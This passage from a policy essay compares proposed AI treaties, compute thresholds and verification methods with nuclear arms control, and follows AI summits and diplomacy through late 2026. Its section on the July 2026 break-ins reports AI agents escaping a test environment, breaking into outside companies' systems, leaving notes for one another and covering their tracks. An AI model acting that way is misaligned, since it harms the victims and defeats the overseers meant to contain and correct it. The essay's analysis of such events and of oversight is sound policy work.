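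This arithmetic appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The draft also shows that a threshold needs many small rules. Chips can work with more or less precise numbers, so a developer could make a training run look smaller by choosing a convenient number format. The draft therefore counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also sets a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models.

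A threshold's main weakness is that methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

OpenAI did not publish how much computing it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 operations. If the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with less than 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. A 2023 treaty that capped computing at GPT-4's level would have allowed it. Such a treaty would need someone with the authority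 to lower the cap, which the test ban never needed.

### Power, release and use

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a verifiable halt to training systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but did not define the phrase. If "powerful" referred to computing, only OpenAI knew the exact limit. If it referred to ability, somebody had to choose the tests, and a new model might beat GPT-4 at programming while doing worse at something else.

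A limit on what AI models can do would be closer to what people fear. Scher and colleagues would prefer one, but they settled for limiting computing power because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it exists. A developer could break a limit on ability by accident and find out only afterwards. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb also badly misjudged its yield, but a test ban avoids this problem by forbidding explosions of any size.

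A ban on releasing untested models would have been closest to what governments discussed at Bletchley, and it would have added little burden, since the leading American companies had already promised such tests. A foreign government can easily see that a model is on sale, but not whether the testers examined that same model, whether they reported honestly or whether passing is good evidence of safety. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a partial remedy in which the tests run in a sealed environment on the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. They doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state, and they say the science of testing is still at an early stage. A rule on release would also leave a company free to train a dangerous model and use it privately.

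Governments have found limits on particular uses easier to accept. A protocol to the convention on conventional weapons forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but does not restrict other lasers. In late 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, cited this understanding as a success in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Both governments gave up very little by agreeing to it, and the agreement will not become outdated as models improve. But neither government can inspect the other's command system, where a line of software would be far harder to find than a missile.

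Of the four limits, a computing threshold is the most like the test ban, because it is a number and the chips are physical objects, though none of the four matches the ban in every respect. Most later work on AI treaties has started from a computing threshold for roughly those reasons.

### What checking would involve

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international security arrangements and concluded that verification would probably be a necessary foundation for any AI agreement. Its clearest example of the danger of omitting it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union was a party to the convention but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

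Inspectors are much better at checking what a government has declared than at finding what it has hidden. The International Atomic Energy Agency had inspectors, but an Iranian opposition group with inside knowledge revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. The need to protect companies' secrets can also limit inspections, and it was part of the reason the United States rejected one method of checking the biological weapons treaty.

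The same division between declared and hidden activity runs through Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been through peer review. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are true, and also that nobody is using other chips in secret. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

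- security features inside the chips, which could record what they compute
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as electricity use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Methods of checking compliance that rely on people could be put to use soon, but nobody knows how well they would work, since a secret project might employ only a few loyal staff. Technical methods could eventually be more exact, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and for now a capable state could probably get around these methods.

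Scher and Thiergart explain how inspectors might combine such evidence to work out how a data centre's chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in thirty days. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10^24 operations needs about 280,000 chip-hours, just under 4 per cent of the total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to prove what the chips were doing for more than 96 per cent of the month, and a cheating operator could still spread the run over several months. A run as large as the estimate for GPT-4 would be far harder to hide, because it would need about 78 per cent of the month's chip-hours.

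A strict limit is thus harder to check than a loose one, just as small underground explosions were harder to identify than large ones.

To confirm the account, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on other computers and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trust with commercial and military secrets. Another option is to restrict what the chips can do. Chips training a model together must exchange data constantly, while running a finished model requires very little exchange. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run, at least until developers learn to train with less communication. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to read anyone's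 code.

In November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit, Scher and Thiergart found that inspections could often substitute for missing technology, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

Some more recent proposals are less ambitious. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence without requiring new chips. It does not cover how to judge whether the work was allowed. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that could be in place within about a year and would show where exported chips are, who uses them and whether the use is prohibited. They designed these checks for American export controls, but think the checks could also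 help monitor an international agreement.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. Its draft would stop progress towards such a system, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. A state that joined would have to:

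- ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training above 10^23 on models that existed before the treaty
- report every run above 10^22 in advance, with its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site
- bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, and update the list at least every 90 days
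- accept continuous checks at those facilities, and switch the chips off if the checks are not good enough
- let inspectors track new chips from the factory, and give 14 days' notice before moving any
- forbid research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train

The thresholds are low. GPT-3 would have needed the inspectors' approval, and GPT-4, on the usual estimate, would have exceeded the ban limit about twentyfold. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. Scher and colleagues chose it partly to leave room for better methods. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what states already had; under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

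A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. A technical body under it could change the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Measured by obligation, precision and delegation, this draft is much harder law than the test ban. It resembles the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy more than anything Kennedy and Khrushchev signed.

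Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful advances, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. They write that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept it, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as confidence-building measures.

Even with the political will, several parts of such an agreement remain unproven. Small groups of chips are the most obvious problem. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk about the unfinished draft, put the limit for such groups at the equivalent of eight H100 chips. The published version sets it at sixteen, with a note that the number may have to come down again. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but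 plenty of companies and universities do.

The ban on research is probably even weaker. Without it, better methods would steadily make the thresholds useless. But researchers can come up with a more efficient training method without a large building, and Scher called this part of the plan hard to verify. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and the small number of people with the necessary skills, only some thousands or tens of thousands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) has since taken up the problem separately.

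The draft also assumes that the danger lies in training new models. If an existing model were dangerous to run, inspectors would have to monitor how people use it, which is much more intrusive. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that no model had clearly reached that point, but they warned that delay would make checking harder.

### Whether anyone could check on China

Sacks rejected the whole approach in September 2026. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he said on Fox News it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured any AI commitments, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, adding that China had already rejected slowing down.

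He had earlier been much more confident about tracking hardware. PC Gamer reported a speech in Washington in which he played down the smuggling of American chips, because they come in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. He said it was "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be". The two statements are compatible, because knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. But in the earlier one he conceded part of the case for monitoring. Some American legislators want to make such checks compulsory, and one told a congressional hearing that he had introduced a bill to require location verification for advanced chips (U.S. Congress, 2025).

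The proposals for monitoring bear on Sacks's claim, though they were not written in response to it. Scher and colleagues think a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Scher compares one H100's electricity use to an average home's, so a site with 50,000 draws as much power as a town with 50,000 homes. New chips are also easier to track than old ones, because a few factories make nearly all the most advanced processors.

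These are estimates by people who want a treaty, and no state has tried to hide a data centre from inspectors. Another difficulty is that safeguards the United States builds into Nvidia's products would not cover chips that China designs and makes itself, so Chinese factories would have to admit monitors too.

Sacks is therefore right that a strict treaty could not be verified only from outside. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is being used for a forbidden training run or permitted work, and current chips are not secure enough for their own records of use to be trusted. He goes too far in calling any verification impossible. Inspectors with continuous access to the largest sites could probably catch a very large training run, mostly using ordinary tools such as cameras, power meters and interviews. China might refuse to let them in, but Baker and colleagues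 suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as governments do in nuclear non-proliferation.

The United States would also have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, but this may not reassure companies that guard their methods closely, just as promises about earthquake inspectors did not reassure Khrushchev. Beijing also has doubts. In September 2026 an account linked to Chinese state media demanded that the United States first show that safety rules work on its own companies.

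Sacks's comparison with the Cold War leaves out that Washington could not verify a complete test ban to its own satisfaction in 1963 either, and settled for a partial one. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, after they had negotiated better ways of measuring explosions.

### Whether a ready draft would have mattered in 2023

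Governments would almost certainly have declined a finished agreement in the summer of 2023 that capped training at the level of GPT-4, because having a draft would not have reduced what they had to give up. A draft with good methods of checking compliance could have lowered their chance of being cheated, but most of those methods still needed years of research.

The detailed draft of the 2025 treaty has been public for almost a year, and neither Washington nor Beijing has taken it up. This is some direct evidence of how governments respond to a very demanding proposal, but little evidence of how they would have received a milder one.

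A draft written by outsiders also differs from one that comes out of negotiations. The Western draft of August 1962 was useful because Western negotiators had learned from years of talks which terms the Soviet Union would refuse. An AI treaty written by researchers in 2023 could have supplied definitions and numbers, and might have saved months later, but the Americans could not have learned from it what China would accept.

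Baker and colleagues think that a severe enough threat could change governments' minds quickly, citing the Cuban missile crisis as an example, but that even then states might cooperate only if they could check on each other. If that is right, the most valuable preparation in 2023 would have been research on verification, because designing, building and testing a secure chip takes longer than the ten days in which diplomats can write a short treaty.

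A ready draft would have had its best chance if it had imposed a smaller duty, such as requiring governments to tell one another whenever a company began a training run above 10^26 operations. The United States adopted that threshold for its own reporting rule two days before the Bletchley Declaration, so a definition was available. Such a run would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for almost four months, and foreign intelligence could probably find a site of that size. China might still have refused to announce its largest projects to Washington two weeks after the new American chip controls. But nobody would have had to stop training anything, and checking would have mattered less because a government would have gained little by failing to report a run.

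## What followed the declarations, and the response to the AI break-ins of 2026

The declarations of 2023 could have been a first step toward binding rules, which often grow out of weaker ones. Governments may also have stopped at declarations only because AI had not yet done visible harm. Later events provide evidence on both ideas, covering three years for the first and just over four months for the second.

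### From Seoul to New Delhi

The governments at Bletchley kept their promise to meet again, the only one that had a date. South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where companies made the most specific commitments of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable and to publish plans for staying below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This was the closest any of the summits came to an agreed limit, although the companies set their own thresholds and nobody outside them could enforce the commitments.

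Governments were more cautious. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU supported a longer statement on the second. The ministers planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not support the statement.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds, although about a dozen companies published their own safety policies around that time. The French government had widened the subject to jobs, culture, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries supported the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government refused for almost the opposite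 reason, saying the text did too little on national security and lacked practical clarity about global governance.

India's summit in February 2026 was larger still. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations supported a declaration mostly about access to AI, skills, economic growth and energy efficiency. Leading companies promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

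| Summit | Governments supporting the main text | United States | China | Most specific promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Yes | No | Companies would stop work on a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | To study AI's effects on energy use and work |
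| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Companies would share usage statistics and test in more languages |

The number of supporters roughly tripled while the texts came to require less on frontier AI. Some of the change probably came from hosts leaving out whatever guests disliked to get more signatures. There was also a better reason to widen the subject, which is that most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so their governments worry more about being unable to use AI than about dangerous models that only a few foreign companies can train.

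### Reporting, testing and scientific advice

Some of the institutions created after 2023 outlasted the summits' focus on frontier risks. In February 2025 the OECD opened the monitoring tool that the G7 had put off in December 2023, a reporting system in which developers complete a long questionnaire about how they follow the Hiroshima code. About twenty organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published answers in the first round. The OECD makes the answers public but does not check them, so a company that exaggerates faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

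Britain, the United States and several other governments set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley. In November 2024 institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network. The British and American institutes tested some new models before release, with the companies' permission. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names but kept the institutes.

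The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members review evidence but may not tell governments what policies to adopt, and the United States voted against their appointment. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on the risk of losing human control over AI. The brief described existing safeguards as "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

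International rules on frontier AI changed only a little in obligation, precision and delegation between 2023 and mid-2026. Delegation rose slightly because outside bodies began to collect reports, test models and assess evidence, though none could give orders. Precision rose in Seoul and fell afterwards. Obligation did not rise, except in the Council of Europe convention, which had separate origins and was not in force.

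### The ozone agreements

The agreements to protect the ozone layer are the standard example of a weak text that led to a strong one. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was vague, but thirty months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

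If the Bletchley Declaration had followed the same timetable as the ozone talks, governments would have signed binding limits on AI by the end of April 2026. By then, they had not begun to negotiate any. A single comparison proves little, and the ozone talks had several advantages that the AI summits lacked.

When governments adopted the Vienna Convention, they also passed a resolution calling for talks on a CFC protocol that they hoped to sign in 1987. Nobody at Bletchley or the later summits gave officials a mandate to draft a treaty. Governments could also measure CFCs in tonnes, and a small number of companies made most of them. The largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The AI companies had no substitute to sell, since a less capable model is worth less to customers.

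The ozone case also involved a shock. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A treaty framework and a plan for a protocol already existed by then, much as negotiators already had a draft test ban when the Cuban crisis began. The 1987 limits are therefore hard to credit to gradual progress alone.

Laws within countries and states are better evidence that voluntary commitments gradually become binding. In September 2025 California adopted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law turned much of what companies had promised in Seoul into a legal duty, with fines of up to a million dollars for a violation. The EU's AI Act had already done something similar for the Hiroshima code. Because most leading American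 developers operate in California, a state law can cover models used around the world. But it cannot bind a Chinese developer that stays out of California, and it gives foreign governments no right to complain.

There are two arguments for the opposite view. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people discover a problem, become enthusiastic about solving it, realize what a solution would cost and gradually lose interest. The summits fit this pattern fairly well, except that only governments' interest in AI's most severe risks declined, while their interest in AI overall kept growing. The change of US president in January 2025 explains part of that decline more simply.

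The other argument is that declarations can take the place of action. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made it in September 2026 about a new international appeal. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. He wanted governments to enforce European AI law and existing laws against computer hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. But a government could enforce these laws while negotiating an agreement. To show that declarations replace laws, a critic would need to find a government that gave up a law because it had a declaration. France, Germany and Italy came close to this in November 2023, when they argued that codes of conduct were enough for general-purpose models, but they lost that argument.

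### The break-ins of July 2026

The first serious test of the belief that governments needed only a visible harm to act came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Hundreds of them got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported that the agents left notes for one another and tried to cover their tracks. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

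Later that month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems after a configuration error gave it internet access during tests. Meta reported a similar case. By November, the known targets of OpenAI's agents included an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

The break-ins meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release did. They were sudden, no company had planned them, and they harmed identifiable victims. They also made the disputed argument about losing control of AI easier to follow, because people who feared this could now point to agents that had left a test and entered somebody else's computers.

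But the break-ins did little harm compared with a nuclear war, an oil spill or even the Castle Bravo test. Nobody is known to have died, and most people noticed no effect in their own lives. The break-ins can therefore help test whether *some* visible harm would have been enough for a binding agreement, but not whether a catastrophe would be.

### The call for control

On 21 September, 67 days after the disclosure, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. The text in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and makes three demands:

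- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and the evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

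The leaders went further than the governments at Bletchley, which had left mandatory testing and capability thresholds to the chair's summary and to future meetings. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). If he meant an agency with inspectors, governments would have to delegate much more authority to it than under any earlier AI text.

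The Call is still a declaration. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no testing regime. It demands "mandatory" testing from companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for one another. The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down or stop.

On launch day, the Finnish list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The list stayed open, and by the next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

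On 21 September, neither the United States nor China had signed the Call. Nor had Britain, South Korea, France or India, so no government that had hosted one of the four AI summits supported it at its launch. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries that had signed. A few signatories, such as Canada and the United Arab Emirates, have companies that train large models, but the leading laboratories are in the United States and China. This is what one would expect from the argument from cost, since a government finds it easy to demand tests and verification when foreign companies will bear most of the burden.

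It is uncertain how much the break-ins contributed to the Call. The leaders mentioned them, but Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people in AI companies. On 8 September, thirteen days before the launch, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. As in 2023, governments had experienced a shock and then warnings from insiders, and it is just as hard to separate the effects of the two.

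### Washington's answer

The first intergovernmental text after the break-ins discouraged new rules. On 2 September, ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American document. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the document is non-binding and advises governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies and consider the cost of delaying a new product. China and Russia supported it. A day earlier, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) had reported that Washington would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

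Some ministers and executives at the meeting did raise the break-ins. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, described a warning from EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen about a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm", not hypothetical harm. He was arguing for light rules, but after July the same principle could justify strict rules for agents.

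Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the EU supported the Carolina Principles, which advised against new regulators, and nineteen days later signed the Call, which asked the UN to explore a new international institution. The two texts are compatible if the first is read as advice about domestic agencies. Still, the same governments supported both so readily that neither text seems to have committed them to much.

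On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, like the commitments President Biden's government obtained in July 2023. The two administrations were very different, but both chose voluntary agreements, partly because they were the quickest option available without Congress.

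| Date in 2026 | Days since disclosure | Step | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 48 | G20 ministers endorse the Carolina Principles | Flexible rules and no new AI regulators |
| 21 September | 67 | Leaders launch the Call for Control | Testing, shared incident reports, a possible international institution |
| 25 September | 71 | The United States and China announce an agreement | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
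| 29 September | 75 | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| 12 November | 119 | Britain and Norway sign a joint statement | Cooperation on testing, defence, computing and governance |
| 19 November | 126 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Continued talks on AI risks |

None of these steps created an international obligation for a state. British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) in two copies, with the formality of a treaty, but its text states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law".

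### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

The agreement between the United States and China matters most here, because any limit on frontier AI would have to include both countries. It came out of Xi's visit to Washington in late September, and the White House described it in a fact sheet posted late on 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The two countries established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

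The obvious comparison is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963.

| | Hotline | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or signed | Day 235, as a signed and binding agreement | Day 71, in government statements |
| Technical details | In an annex to the agreement | None published by day 126 |
| In service | Day 306 | No date given |
| When to use it | "In time of emergency" | After serious AI incidents, so far undefined |
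| Who is likely to notice the trouble first | A government | A company |

The annex to the hotline agreement specified a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a reserve. Each country would supply the other with teleprinters that used its own alphabet. The link opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing.

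The AI channel was announced much sooner after the shock, but the two governments had settled far less about it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share. Two months later, even the basic commitment sounded weaker. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other.

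The hotline agreement did not define an emergency either, so the lack of a definition is not in itself a defect. Kennedy and Khrushchev would have known when they were in an emergency. With AI, the developer or the victim may know about an incident long before either government does. Hugging Face had already disclosed the July break-in when OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, American officials could not have used a channel to Beijing to explain the accident until OpenAI told them what had happened. Unlike the hotline, a working channel for AI incidents therefore needs a domestic requirement that companies report them quickly.

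Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because an American company's runaway agent would look to Chinese officials much like an American cyberattack. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem, and in 1971 they promised in a separate binding agreement to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement, reached almost nine years after the Cuban crisis, is probably a closer model for the AI channel than the hotline is.

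### The Shenzhen meeting

Before his trip to China in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped to use the new dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also said that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports him as saying that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI.

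Those differences were public on 19 November, when leaders of Pacific countries met in Shenzhen. Trump told them AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that required careful management. According to Daily Sabah, he then said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that held the technology back. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a signatory of the Call, had said the day before that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

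Xi took a different position from Trump. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that he told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Earlier in the year he had called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But it is easy to speak in favour of international rules when the other main power is certain to block them, and Xi named no limit that China would accept on its own models. China had also not signed the Call when it was launched.

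The break-ins had changed almost nothing in what either leader said about global rules for AI. At the same annual meeting a year earlier, long before the break-ins, Xi had promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials wanted to base in Shanghai. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

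They may have made a difference on narrower subjects. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement, one involving humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other only in "major" operations. Either would be broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of Xi's words was more general. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

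Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its chip controls again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. The United States had also issued a new chip rule in October 2023, fifteen days before the Bletchley Declaration. In both years, the two governments agreed on general statements about AI without easing their rivalry over chips.

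### What the second shock does to the explanations

Events so far weigh against the claim that visible harm was all that was missing in 2023 for a binding limit. After the visible harm of July 2026, governments responded with voluntary texts, as they had after ChatGPT's release. But leaders also put verification and an international institution into a joint statement, which no AI summit had done, and the two main powers began to discuss warning each other. Visible harm seems to have widened what leaders would discuss without making a binding limit acceptable to the states that mattered.

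The events of 2026 most strengthen the argument from cost and rivalry. The United States and China agreed in principle within 71 days to a warning channel, which takes away no weapon, product or lead, but they accepted no limit on the models themselves. Nobody at Bletchley had proposed a mutual duty that demanded so little, so until 2026 no one could tell whether governments would accept one. Two governments now tentatively have, which suggests that fear and distrust were not extreme enough to rule out every kind of agreement. A binding agreement on the channel would be much stronger evidence.

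The break-ins also show that alarm can strengthen the case against a limit as well as the case for one. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. To a government that reasons this way, restraint looks riskier when there is evidence that AI agents can break into computers. That reasoning was weaker after the Cuban crisis, when extra warheads added little.

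The break-ins may not have caused the dialogue. Trump and Xi were already improving relations, and they announced the AI agreement together with tariff cuts and a board to manage trade. Biden and Xi had agreed to AI talks in November 2023 without any comparable incident, and those talks led to a single meeting, in Geneva in 2024. American and Chinese records from before July would show whether Washington had planned to propose a channel anyway.

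The lack of a ready draft partly explains why governments again relied on voluntary company promises and general principles in the autumn of 2026. The draft treaty of 2025 was available, but it would have required far more than Washington or Beijing would consider. But the 1971 agreement was a short, tested model for a simple duty to report incidents, so officials could not blame the delay on having nothing to start from.

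The 2026 events provide the least evidence about verification. Signatories of the Call asked for an institution that could enable it, while David Sacks argued that nobody could verify Chinese promises. Neither main power proposed a limit, so verification never became the obstacle to one. In 1963 it became an obstacle only after both sides had said they wanted a ban.

### Why a few months may be too short

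A historian who judged the Cuban crisis after 126 days, on 3 March 1963, would have misjudged it. Kennedy and Khrushchev were deadlocked over the number of inspections, the hotline was more than three months away, and no one had arranged the Moscow talks. The same point after ChatGPT's release was 5 April 2023, before the G7's digital ministers had met in Takasaki. Over the same number of days, governments produced more texts after the break-ins than after either earlier shock.

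Governments have also acted much faster when the harm was worse and the duty was light. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. On 26 September, 153 days after the explosion, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which entered into force a month later. They had an international agency to host the negotiations, and it had published guidelines on the same subject the year before.

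On that timetable, governments would adopt a binding duty to report AI incidents by 16 December 2026. Nothing published by the end of November suggests that they will. The hotline or the test ban might be a fairer comparison. At the hotline's pace, the United States and China would have until 8 March 2027 to sign a working agreement, and at the test ban's pace they would have until 23 April.

The next evidence was due in December, when the G20 leaders were to meet at Trump's golf club near Miami. They were expected to adopt the Carolina Principles, and Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year. American politics may change what is possible soon afterwards, since Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections and a new Congress takes office in January 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, one analyst expected Democrats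 to press for stricter chip controls. The new Congress could bring tougher oversight of American companies and worse relations with China in the same year.
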